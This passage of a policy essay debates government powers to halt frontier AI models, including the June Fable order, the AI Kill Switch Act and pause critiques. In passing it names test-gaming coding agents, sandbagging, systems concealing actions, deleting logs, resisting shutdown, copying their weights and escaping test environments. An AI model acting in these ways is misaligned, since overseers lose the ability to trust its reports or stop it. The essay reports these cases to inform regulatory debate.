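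His presumption is sensible, because people can defend almost any blunder with a story about the good that will come of it. The supporters do have a mechanism, which is that the order changed what people believed governments would do. But officials could also learn from it that they need not publish evidence before they halt a model, and companies could learn to hide what their models can do. The analyst Dylan Patel wrote that OpenAI now needed to "sandbag" its next release, meaning make it look weaker than it was, so that the government would leave it alone. Mowshowitz couldn't tell whether Patel was joking. If companies did this, officials would find it harder to recognise the model they most needed to stop.

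A discredited order might also make the next halt harder by uniting people against it. Anton Leicht, whose post Mowshowitz quotes, thought the government had picked the most ill-conceived restriction imaginable, so legally doubtful and economically harmful that it would probably "go down in flames". Leicht found that reassuring because he was thinking about European access to US models, but it is a reason for anyone who wants governments to halt models to worry. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham, told The Cognitive Revolution that he also doubts the order's legal basis. If a judge agreed, companies would have a precedent for resisting halts.

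But most of the opposition that formed in June was not of this kind. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) describes an open letter that the group helped draft. The letter, dated 14 June, asked the government to reconsider and return to a more transparent process. In the same statement, the group accepts that states have a right to regulate their companies. People who hold that view might well support a better-run halt later.

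### Whether the damage can wait

The last premise compares two kinds of loss, and Shapira illustrates the worse one with what he calls the Icarus graph. In it, life improves with each new model, as Icarus enjoyed flying closer to the sun, until some breakthrough lets AI take over AI research, after which people can no longer stop it. No moment on the way up feels like the right one to stop. Shapira would be "bummed" to stop today, but he would do it because he thinks each successful gamble brings the point of no return closer.

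Narayanan objected that companies were about to spend a trillion dollars or more on AI infrastructure over two years, and that a pause would cause a depression. He thought policymakers would never accept a certain depression to avoid a vague disaster. Shapira answered that the models people already have could create enough value to justify the investment. Neither offered an estimate that would settle this. Even if Narayanan is right, his objection partly supports Shapira's case, because it implies that stopping gets harder with every data centre companies build. An early precedent would therefore be more useful than a late one.

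However, Fable was not about to become impossible to stop. The administration said it feared that users would get help with hacking, and officials could have taken another week to check Amazon's finding and still withdrawn the model afterwards. The danger of losing the last chance to stop an uncontrollable system therefore could not justify the haste of 12 June. It can only justify haste with some later model, so the case for welcoming this order rests almost entirely on the precedent it sets.

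Bad procedure can also do harm that is hard to repair. Dave Kasten, another writer Mowshowitz quotes, feared that foreign researchers who lost access to their own laboratories' models would leave for laboratories abroad. He compared this to 1955, when the United States deported the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who went on to work on China's missiles. The controls were brief, which probably limited this harm, but nobody could have known on 12 June that they would be.

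Fixing the procedure also takes people who understand the technology. Sam Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, told The Cognitive Revolution that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had been on "total lockdown". He said its staff, who include machine-learning engineers, could not take meetings or publish their research, while officials with little AI background made the decisions. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post doubted that education would help, arguing that politicians will not think like AI researchers and that any government that decides who gets frontier AI will keep making such mistakes. If the commenter is right, supporters may never get the better procedure they are waiting for.

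Even someone who cares only about preventing a catastrophe has to consider the backlash, because a clumsy order can make the next improvised halt easier and still make a timely halt less likely overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government has a 10% chance of stopping a truly dangerous model in time by improvising and a further 30% chance of doing so under a competent law, for a total of 40%. If a clumsy order raises the first figure to 15% but discredits the idea enough to lower the second to 20%, the total falls to 35%. Supporters therefore have to argue that the precedent raises the chance of a timely halt by more than the backlash lowers it.

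Rosenblatt and Shapira have partial answers. Rosenblatt argues that much bigger events are coming, and that it will matter then whether competent, well-informed people are in a position to act. In this view, quarrelling over a local mistake damages the relationships needed to put them there, even if the critics are right about the mistake. Shapira concedes more, saying that he would take the win but that it was probably time for a new administration. His view is most plausible if the precedent outlasts the officials who set it, so that the public still recognizes what a government can do and more careful successors can act on that without copying the method. Both answers depend on work beyond the order itself, such as training officials and agreeing in advance on what would trigger a halt. Shapira accepts this, and his main advice is to "get ready to pause".

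### Who should have to prove that a model is safe

Some people who disliked the government's procedure still had little sympathy for Anthropic. The company had stressed that Amazon's researchers found only minor, known software flaws, but these critics cared more that a safeguard had let through a request it should have blocked. The safeguard presumably could not tell known flaws from unknown ones, so an attacker might have used the same technique to find new ones. The critics were also unimpressed that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, since an attacker needs only one that works for the task at hand and can switch to another when it fails. No outsider had certified that the safeguards and the monitoring behind them were good enough as a whole. On this view, the order did some good if companies must now prove that a model is safe, instead of waiting for others to prove that it is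 dangerous.

Mowshowitz puts the burden of proof on the accusers. On The Cognitive Revolution, Narayanan relayed an account from a security researcher who had read the paper behind the complaint. The testers had reportedly planted flaws in code, asked Fable to fix it, and called its help a bypass of the safeguards. Mowshowitz replied that older models do this without objection, and that if the technique were dangerous, someone could easily point the model at real software and demonstrate it. He is asking whether Fable gave attackers anything new, which matters more for deciding whether to recall a model within hours. The critics are asking whether its safeguards work, which matters more for deciding whether to trust the same safeguards on a much stronger model.

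A strict burden of proof would also affect many developers besides Anthropic. In *Trump asks the impossible of Anthropic*, Marcus argues that systems that predict the next piece of text "simply aren't built for safety", whoever makes them. He thinks the choice is to curtail language models until there is a better technology or live with the consequences. Shapira could accept a standard that no new model meets, since he wants to stop upgrades anyway. But officials did not apply such a standard in June, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed online. Hammond, who thought the order was bad policy, complained that even a bad law should apply equally to everyone.

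It is unclear what Anthropic finally had to prove. In *Fable 6 The Return of the King*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's warning that its tightened safeguards would temporarily send some routine coding and debugging to an older model, Opus 4.8. He thinks Anthropic calmed officials by making the safeguards stupider. If so, customers got a less useful product in order to reassure the government, and may have got little safety in return. The burden of proof can improve safety only if companies know what would count as proof, and they could not learn that from the terms of Fable's return.

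### The June predictions six months later

By December 2026, half of the year that Yudkowsky wanted to wait had passed. The strongest support for the precedent argument came on 26 June, when OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* describes this as the government's decision to restrict access. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI was not in a public feud with the administration, so the episode counts somewhat against the theory that officials act only against companies they dislike, though officials did treat OpenAI more gently. It is also hard to tell how much the June order contributed, because the White House had resisted wider access to Mythos and discussed pre-release review before the order. Members of Congress later proposed shutdown powers too, but some lawmakers had wanted those for other reasons.

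Yudkowsky and Leicht had both expected the order to fail. It was short-lived, but it was not an outright failure, because the administration lifted it in return for promises from Anthropic about security and future releases. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats the reversal as a major change in US controls after repeated flip-flopping. A company watching this would have learned that the government can halt a model, but also that it may change its mind within three weeks. That possibility limits the effect on investors that Yudkowsky hoped for, since a short interruption costs much less than a lasting ban.

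The feared backlash has not come from Anthropic, which had more reason than anyone to turn against the power to halt. The company said on the night of the order that it supported a power to block unsafe models under a fair statutory process, and Amodei later proposed one form of the power to halt himself. Anthropic's views seem largely unchanged by the experience.

The worry about bad habits has held up better. Four days after the order, Kahn argued in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* (2026) that the United States now had a licensing regime it did not want to admit to. When Fable returned, Kahn still called US AI policy a mess in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (2026). The administration's framework for reviewing models was still secret in October, and even the more orderly November rule on chips let officials single out one company by letter.

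These acts also differ from the halt that Shapira wants and that Soares thinks possible. The June order and the GPT-5.6 request restricted who could use a finished model, and the November rule restricted who could use certain chips. None of them stopped a US company from training a more capable model.

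## The case for supporting the power only under legal limits

Two days before the government took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline, the company's head, Amodei, called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for a law that would let officials block or withdraw any model that failed high safety standards. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. On the night of the order, Anthropic protested against it and repeated the request for a law. The company wanted "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and complained that the order did not follow those principles.

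This position is coherent, though some people thought it was inconsistent or that Anthropic had simply got what it asked for. Several writers with no stake in Anthropic hold some version of it. They think a government should be able to block a dangerous model, but only through a public process that the developer can contest.

### What the supporters ask for

Amodei would limit the power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. A qualified third party would have to test any model above a threshold of computing power. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Officials could then block or deter a release if they judged from the tests that the risk was unacceptable. The law would also have to protect companies against political favouritism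 and arbitrary decisions, though his essay does not explain how.

The limits matter to Amodei because he also fears governments. In the same essay, he warns that a state with powerful AI could use automated weapons and mass surveillance to get around democratic control. He worries that neither governments nor companies can safely hold all of AI's power, and he wants checks on both.

Anthropic has an interest in how such a law turns out. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the proposals went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and said critics would probably accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. A threshold based on computing power would exempt small developers from the tests, which weakens that accusation. The accusation is more plausible coming from a company about to reach the frontier, which would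 have to start paying for the kind of testing that Anthropic already does. Amodei published his conditions before the June order, so he did not invent them to escape it.

Mowshowitz had taken a similar position in May, when news broke that the White House might review models before their release. He called this prior restraint, a legal term for stopping a publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. He thought a good system of prior restraint would eventually be necessary, if it applied only to the biggest models of the leading laboratories and used formal procedures that were hard to abuse. But he expected the government to build a bad one, because critics had attacked anyone who proposed such a system while there was still time to design it, leaving officials to improvise once a model frightened them. He predicted that well-connected companies would get early access and learn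 to exploit the system, and that insiders would use controlled access against outsiders.

Even after the June order, Mowshowitz wrote in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the White House "absolutely needs" to be able to demand that a company take a model offline for a good reason, and that it should get some deference when it claims an emergency. Someone then has to check the claim, and in this case an outsider could do so quickly. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm, read Amazon's paper and published a response within a week of the order. She thought that getting Fable to fix flawed code should never have led to an export control. She is only one expert, and officials may have had other evidence. Still, her speed suggests that people could have deferred to the government on the Friday, but didn't need to keep doing so for 18 days.

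*Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, gives the most precise list of conditions: a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and independent checks on whether it was right. A threshold lets companies know in advance what could get a model withdrawn. Written reasons let them appeal without mostly guessing at what to rebut, and make it harder for officials to offer several explanations, as they did in June. Independent checks matter because officials who have ordered a halt will rarely want to find that they were wrong. Krikorian complains that a single letter was enough to switch a model off, even though developers have elaborate reviews and tests for switching one on.

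### Supporting a kind of rule without supporting every version

Advocates are not being inconsistent if they support a kind of rule but oppose one example of it. Someone who supports drug regulation because it protects patients can object, for the same reason, when a regulator withdraws a drug because its maker criticised the president. Amodei had asked for a power to act on the results of independent tests. Lutnick's order did not rest on any published test, so it lacked what was supposed to justify the power.

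A better objection is a prediction about how the power would be used. Advocates can support a kind of rule, but Congress passes a particular text, officials whom the advocates did not choose apply it, and their successors inherit it. Mowshowitz quotes a commentator from the Abundance Institute, a think tank that opposes pre-release approval, who considers such authority ripe for abuse under any administration. He also quotes Danielle Fong, who joked that the Trump White House would seize the power, lose the midterm elections (as it did in November) and leave a left-wing successor to regulate AI for ever. Thierer told Reason, in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, that a compulsory kill switch for any information technology would be extraordinarily dangerous if a government abused it. If these predictions are right, having wanted a better law is a poor defence for advocates who supported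 the power.

Mowshowitz largely accepts the prediction, since he thinks governments will implement the power badly by default. He still does not oppose the power altogether, because he thinks officials were always going to step in once they understood what frontier models could do. On this view, refusing to write rules leads to intervention without rules. Even Neil Chilson, who told Mowshowitz's readers that pre-release review would be a bad idea, has argued that arbitrary, informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour the well connected.

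Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, gives a similar answer to the fear that companies would capture a new regulator. In June, Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed his researchers' finding to the Treasury secretary, and about a day later the Commerce Department acted on it. Nobody outside the government knows whether a third party had checked the claim. Rasser thinks letting private, unchecked claims decide public outcomes is already a form of capture. He wants Congress to create a review agency with its own emergency powers, proportionate remedies and safeguards against capture, and he would apply the same process to every developer whose models raise comparable concerns. His argument doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith, because he thinks even sound evidence needs a proper process.

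But these replies work best if a new law replaces the improvised powers, and a law could easily leave them in place. The main bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, does not amend export-control law or make its own procedure the only route to a shutdown. An administration that found the procedure inconvenient could send another letter like Lutnick's. The Atlantic Council expects a clear legal standard to help companies and courts resist a future administration that departs from it, but concedes that a statute cannot stop an administration from doing so.

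Conditional support also means opposing bills that fail the conditions. An advocate who lists conditions but backs every proposal anyway supports the power unconditionally in practice, so it is worth checking how many of the conditions the actual proposals meet.

### How the designs compare

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It covers AI systems built with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), could order them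 to use it after a "covered incident". According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself, and officials would get no direct access to its servers.

The bill is partly a graduated scheme. When the secretary writes the rules on what companies must be able to do, he or she must consider options that include slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities and moving customers to an earlier version. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, contrasts this with June, when in his view officials had no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. He describes the principle as restricting first and shutting down only when nothing less will do. But although an emergency order must be proportionate to the incident, the bill does not require the secretary to try a milder measure first.

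European Union law already includes a comparable power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it may ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that ignores the request risks a large fine. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company and make any promises the company offers legally binding. Anthropic and Lutnick did something similar in June, but no law set out the steps. Under the Act, a company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. In an urgent case the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible.

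The Atlantic Council would divide the work among several US agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate models, and the export-control bureau could restrict a model only if the center had made a written finding. This would stop one office from making the accusation, judging it and enforcing the result. It would also depend heavily on a center that is underfunded and has no confirmed director. The think tank also warns that companies may stop sharing information if what they share can lead to a restriction, so it wants thresholds for review that don't depend on what companies volunteer.

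Amodei's scheme is graduated differently, because the duties grow with the danger. Anthropic's page *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which shares its title with his essay, describes a path that starts with transparency, moves to independent evaluation, and ends with a power to block or deter releases. Amodei adds that stricter measures may become necessary if models come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

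| Design | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence required | Notice | Appeal | Time limit | Penalties | Government's own systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already occurred: mass harm, resistance to shutdown, concealment or pursuit of an unintended goal | Homeland Security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the intelligence director | The secretary's determination, with no stated standard of proof | None before an order | To the secretary within 48 hours; to a federal appeals court within 60 days | None | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | Not mentioned |
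| EU AI Act | Necessity; for risk-reduction measures, a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk | European Commission | Stated grounds; a formal evaluation before risk-reduction measures | At least 10 working days, unless urgent | To the EU courts | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Exempt if solely for military, defence or national security use |
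| Atlantic Council | Public criteria; for emergency orders, broad and ongoing harm | Export-control bureau, after a finding by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Written finding, sent to Congress within 48 hours | A period set in the criteria | A process set in the criteria | 30 days, unless new evidence justifies renewal | None proposed | Not mentioned |
| Amodei's essay | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | The government | Compulsory third-party tests | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Separate limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance |

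The Kill Switch Act only partly meets Krikorian's conditions. It has a list of triggers and a right of appeal, but the secretary would not have to give the company written reasons. The bill requires a report to Congress describing the determination behind the order, but it sets no deadline for the report and does not require anyone to publish it. The only independent check is a court. Some safety groups endorsed the bill anyway. MacKenzie writes in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* that Americans for Responsible Innovation regards it as a commonsense safeguard, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* also lists ControlAI, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI among its backers. These groups may see the bill as a first draft to improve. If they would support it unchanged, critics can fairly doubt that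 they treat the missing safeguards as conditions.

The last column should worry people who fear governments as well as AI. A model the army runs for itself could also escape human control, and a government that can switch off every model except its own gains power over everyone else. Amodei comes closest to addressing these risks. He suggests that a court or legal review panel could hold an off switch for autonomous weapons, and he would ban their use inside the country.

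### One emergency under the Kill Switch Act

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that maintains software for hospitals. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, its engineers discover that the agent has been deleting entries from its own activity logs. They don't know whether this is a bug or something worse. Under the Kill Switch Act, a system that conceals its actions from a monitoring mechanism has caused a covered incident even if it has hurt nobody. The company has 15 days to report the incident, but it calls CISA at noon that day.

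By late afternoon the secretary has to decide whether to shut the agent down. If it is preparing to spread through hospital networks, every hour matters. If it merely has a bug, a shutdown could hurt more patients than the agent would. The bill requires the secretary to consult two other officials and determine that an incident has occurred, but it doesn't require a test by outside experts or a hearing for the company, either of which could take days. The secretary could suspend only the affected accounts, but nobody can rule out that the agent is preparing to spread, so at 5 p.m. the secretary orders a complete shutdown. The company must obey as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, and warn the hospitals as far as it can, though some will probably find out only when their software stops working.

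On Tuesday at 9 a.m. the engineers find that a faulty update had set the agent to save storage space, and it had deleted old logs. The company petitions the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary, acting through the same agency that handled the order, has until Sunday morning to reply. If the secretary doesn't reply by then, the petition counts as refused. If the company had taken the full 48 hours to prepare its petition, the deadline for a reply would have been 5 p.m. on the following Monday, a week after the shutdown.

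The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and is unclear about whether the company may sue while its petition is pending. The order never expires. A hospital could therefore go without the software for months because of a fault that engineers explained in one day.

A rich company might be tempted to defy the order. The secretary could fine it up to $20 million a day, but only after notice and a hearing. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for coverage, takes in about $1.4 million a day and could not survive such fines for long. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be a little over a third of daily revenue, and a chief executive who was sure the government was wrong might decide to pay it. The attorney general could also sue, but a lawsuit takes time too.

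The bill is right to put speed ahead of review in the first eight hours, but it still does so on Tuesday, when the emergency is over. The Atlantic Council's reforms would restrict the secretary too much at the start, because they would require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before an order. There was no such harm on Monday afternoon, so the secretary could not have acted even if the agent had been as dangerous as everyone feared. The think tank's 30-day limit would eventually have released the hospitals, but it would not have shortened the June order, which lasted only 18 days.

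A law could avoid both problems by requiring more evidence the longer an order lasts. Officials might need only credible signs of danger to halt a model for the first three days, a written finding by independent testers to extend the order for two weeks, and a judge's approval to extend it further. Moussouris's quick response suggests that experts could keep to such a schedule, at least when the allegation is as simple as the one against Fable. A subtle claim that a model was deceiving its developers might take much longer to test, and a judge would then have to decide whether to keep the model halted without a clear answer.

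### Objections to the designs

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The Kill Switch Act names the official but is vague about when a shutdown is justified. Only one of its triggers has a numerical threshold, which is unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. Another trigger applies when a system pursues, outside testing, a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this includes a coding agent that quietly edits a test so that its program appears to pass, which is hardly an emergency. Incidents like this are common enough that an official who disliked a company would soon have grounds to shut down its system.

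The same wording may not cover the events that inspired the bill. Its sponsors cited the June order, but a person who jailbreaks a model and uses it for hacking is misusing a system that follows instructions. To act, the secretary would have to argue that the model was pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach is also a doubtful case, since it began in an internal test of an unreleased model and the bill excludes structured testing. A government lawyer could reply that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment, but that question should be settled before an emergency.

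Supporters can answer that some vagueness is unavoidable. Amodei thinks a law written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most important risks, because nobody knew what form they would take. This is a fair reason to keep the categories broad, but it doesn't explain why most of them have no threshold of severity. The Atlantic Council wants the law to distinguish a bug that a company can patch from a national-security emergency. That distinction would exclude most trivial cases without requiring anyone to predict what a catastrophe will look like. The bill lets the secretary update its definitions every year, but only those that determine which companies and systems it covers.

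Thierer told Reason that regulation can create "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies do only what the government requires instead of competing to be safer. Amodei's experience partly supports him. He says that when Anthropic gives itself a rigid list of safety requirements, minor ones can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while serious risks turn out to be missing from the list.

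This objection is weak against the Kill Switch Act, which mainly requires companies to be able to turn their systems off. Inspectors can test that ability in a drill, and a company gains little by exceeding the requirement. The objection is stronger against pre-release tests, because a developer can learn to pass a known test without making its model much safer. Evaluators could make this harder by changing their tests often. But if they are private firms that compete for developers' business, as Amodei's plan allows, they will have a reason to go easy on their customers. Even so, a minimum standard would improve the practices of any developer that now falls below it.

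Thierer also thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a bill to stop a cyber intrusion immediately. Two of the bill's own triggers, a system sabotaging its shutdown and a system gaining unauthorized access to its own parameters, support his view. A system that has copied its parameters to someone else's computers will keep running after the developer has switched off all its own machines.

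Lieu answers that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". The bill would require companies to build and maintain the switch in advance, which should help their own engineers even if no official ever gives an order. An order could also deal with a company that can stop its model but doesn't want to lose the revenue. These are good replies, but they justify only a power that officials can use early. The 15 days companies have to report an incident look far too long for that. Amodei asks for prompt reporting, and a deadline of hours would fit the rest of the bill much better.

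### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee when Broadband Breakfast reported on it on 26 November. Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January. If Congress does not pass it by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Lieu claims that 86% of voters support requiring companies to maintain a shutdown capability. That figure does not measure how many voters trust the government to decide when to use it.

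A second bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would do more to produce the evidence that a fair halt needs. It would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress might combine it with related bills for a vote in December. But the original text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas. On 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would let states keep stricter laws, but she had not published its text a week later. Lieu also opposes a federal ceiling on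 state rules and is drafting his own bill on testing and auditing.

Both bills may do better in the next Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, and Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House. Those majorities are too small to override a veto, which takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so any such law will need Trump's acceptance or many Republican votes. If the law resembles the Kill Switch Act, Trump's Homeland Security secretary will be the first to hold the power. Democrats who plan to spend the next two years investigating his administration will have to decide whether to give it that power.

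## The case against giving governments the power

A Democrat who doesn't trust Trump's Homeland Security secretary with the power to halt AI might happily give it to the next secretary. Other critics would not give it to any government, though some of them agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Their fear of permanent tyranny is mostly about a long global pause, but their objections about lobbying, unequal access and censorship also apply to a power to recall a single model.

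### Lobbyists and exemptions

*AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) argues that AI's danger, the usual reason for wanting governments to control it, doesn't justify that control. The danger shows that private companies have bad incentives, but advocates of government intervention must also show that it would improve them. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill cannot vote for the officials in charge, because they live in other countries or have not been born yet. Those officials gain more from beating military rivals and helping small, well-organised groups that will notice the favour than from protecting these people. Tabarrok saw signs of this in a 2023 Senate hearing on AI, where senators asked about royalties for local news and for the country singer Garth Brooks. One senator quoted Sam Altman's warning that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, then suggested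 that Altman might have been thinking of jobs.

Tabarrok's main example is the US environmental movement of the 1970s, which he considers about as successful as AI safety campaigners could hope to be. The movement won the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of projects before they build, fund or approve them. According to him, the Act now has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, and for highways but not for high-speed rail. Shell can afford the paperwork more easily than a clean-energy start-up. A law meant to protect the environment therefore slows the move away from fossil fuels. Tabarrok expects something similar from AI licensing, because officials would approve models much as they now approve construction projects.

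The claim about delay has some support. Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Office of Science and Technology Policy* also blames the Act's rules for major delays in energy. But the foundation is a libertarian think tank that generally favours deregulation, and a law can cause delays without favouring fossil fuels.

Even if Tabarrok is right about the Act, the comparison with AI is imperfect. Environmentalists wanted companies to build solar farms, so delays worked against them. Many people who fear advanced AI want companies to build it more slowly, so burdensome licensing would give them part of what they want. The comparison works better if the most dangerous projects get the exemptions, as Tabarrok expects. He points out that governments regulated nuclear power strictly while racing each other to build nuclear weapons. With AI, the exemptions might go to military systems and well-connected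 companies.

The Act is only one environmental law, and defenders of regulation can point to the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals. To predict whether AI regulation will turn out badly, we need to know why some laws do. One plausible reason is that approving projects one at a time gives lobbyists something to bargain over each time, while a ban on a named substance gives them much less. A power to recall individual models would be vulnerable in the same way, because officials would have to judge each model separately.

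Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best reply in the discussion under Tabarrok's essay. He agrees that regulation often misfires but thinks a world without it is even more likely to end badly. He compares regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. Another commenter asked why anyone who thinks politicians are too short-sighted would leave the problem to companies that care about the next quarter's profits.

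Tabarrok answered that companies can be better than politicians at looking ahead. A retiring farmer has a reason not to exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm, while a politician at the end of a final term has nothing to sell. This argument works for damage to a company's own property but doesn't work well for a catastrophe. The price of a farm doesn't include damage to the neighbours' land, and an AI company's shareholders would bear only a tiny part of the loss if its model killed millions of people. Tabarrok accepts that AI companies harm others, but he doubts whether governments can reliably make them stop.

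Kokotajlo doesn't support regulation in general either. He wants companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody can run a secret project. He also sees an advantage in campaigning for a plain pause, because it is harder for companies to capture than complicated rules. If he is right, Tabarrok's objection applies more strongly to a discretionary power to recall particular models than to a halt for everyone, even though the recall power sounds more moderate.

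Critics can also take the objection too far. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, describes writers who accept that AI could kill thousands or millions of people and say they want targeted rules, yet oppose the bills that contain such rules. He makes this complaint despite being sceptical of AI regulation in general. Lobbyists could corrupt almost any law, so a critic who treats that possibility as decisive will find almost no bill to support. Tabarrok's argument is more useful as a test of a particular bill, because supporters then have to ask who would gain from distorting the bill and how they would do it.

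### Why a temporary pause might not end

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) opposes a global pause. She thinks governments are unlikely to agree to one, and that if they did, the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent global tyranny much more likely, which she also counts as an existential catastrophe. She refers readers to Matthew Barnett for the details of how a pause could lead to tyranny. She also expects the question of when to lift a pause to become a culture war that has little to do with the state of safety research.

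*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023) estimates a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date will delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could also regulate it so strictly that nobody can build it, which Barnett compares to nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has barely grown since 1990. Or they could start with a temporary pause and extend it. His example is Germany, which announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and later phased out nuclear power completely.

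This history supports him only in part. Germany closed its last nuclear plants in April 2023, but it had already enacted a phase-out in 2002. Angela Merkel's government had extended the plants' lives only in late 2010, a few months before the accident. The moratorium suspended that extension, so Germany was returning to an older plan. The example shows that a temporary halt can help a well-organised movement win something permanent. A pause on AI could likewise help people who want to stop AI for other reasons, such as protecting their jobs. But the German example is weaker evidence that a temporary pause becomes permanent by itself. Barnett also lists moratoria that ended fairly quickly, including scientists' 1974 moratorium on combining DNA from different organisms.

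Barnett's argument about proof does not depend on Germany. Many people who fear loss of control worry that an AI system could hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely, and nobody has a method for proving that a new system isn't doing this. Barnett doubts that companies would find such a proof within decades if ending a pause required one. Lifting a long pause would also be frightening, because chips would have improved in the meantime and developers could suddenly train much more powerful models.

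Barnett then argues that a very long pause would need something like a world government. Any country that broke the pause could become immensely rich, and governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, even though a country gains much less from being one. Enforcement would also get harder every year. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so even a ban that made hardware eleven times as expensive might lose its effect within a decade. Developers also find better algorithms through small experiments and published papers. To stop that, governments would have to police what is, in Barnett's words, "ordinarily considered free speech".

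He concludes that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he admits this is uncertain. He would accept one if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he didn't think the evidence came close to showing that.

### Whether controlling chips means watching everyone

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks critics exaggerate how much surveillance a pause would need. His *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) defends Plan A, the forecasting group AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. Chip factories, the companies that buy the chips and the data centres that house them would have to register with their governments and accept inspections. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts about their work and have to be able to prove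 that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually, either government would be able to halt the chips remotely.

Alexander compares this to US controls on addictive medicines. Factories and pharmacies have to register, submit to inspections and record sales. The rules irritate doctors and occasionally cause shortages, but a month's supply of the anti-anxiety drug Xanax still costs about $14, and the system has not turned the country into a police state. He guesses that Plan A would make the chip industry more annoying to work in than about 95% of US industries, up from about 50% now.

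Most people would notice little at first, because frontier training needs specialised chips that cost about $40,000 each and are not found in their laptops. The largest successful training run spread across many locations reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that used specialised chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble in secret.

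This is a good answer to the claim that all AI regulation leads to surveillance of everybody, and some opponents of licensing accept part of the answer. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* describes hardware limits as by far the most feasible restriction that doesn't severely override constitutional authority and individual rights. It also argues that officials can apply a numerical limit on computing power fairly to every company, while licences invite double standards. The same essay calls proposals to monitor engineers and researchers alarming.

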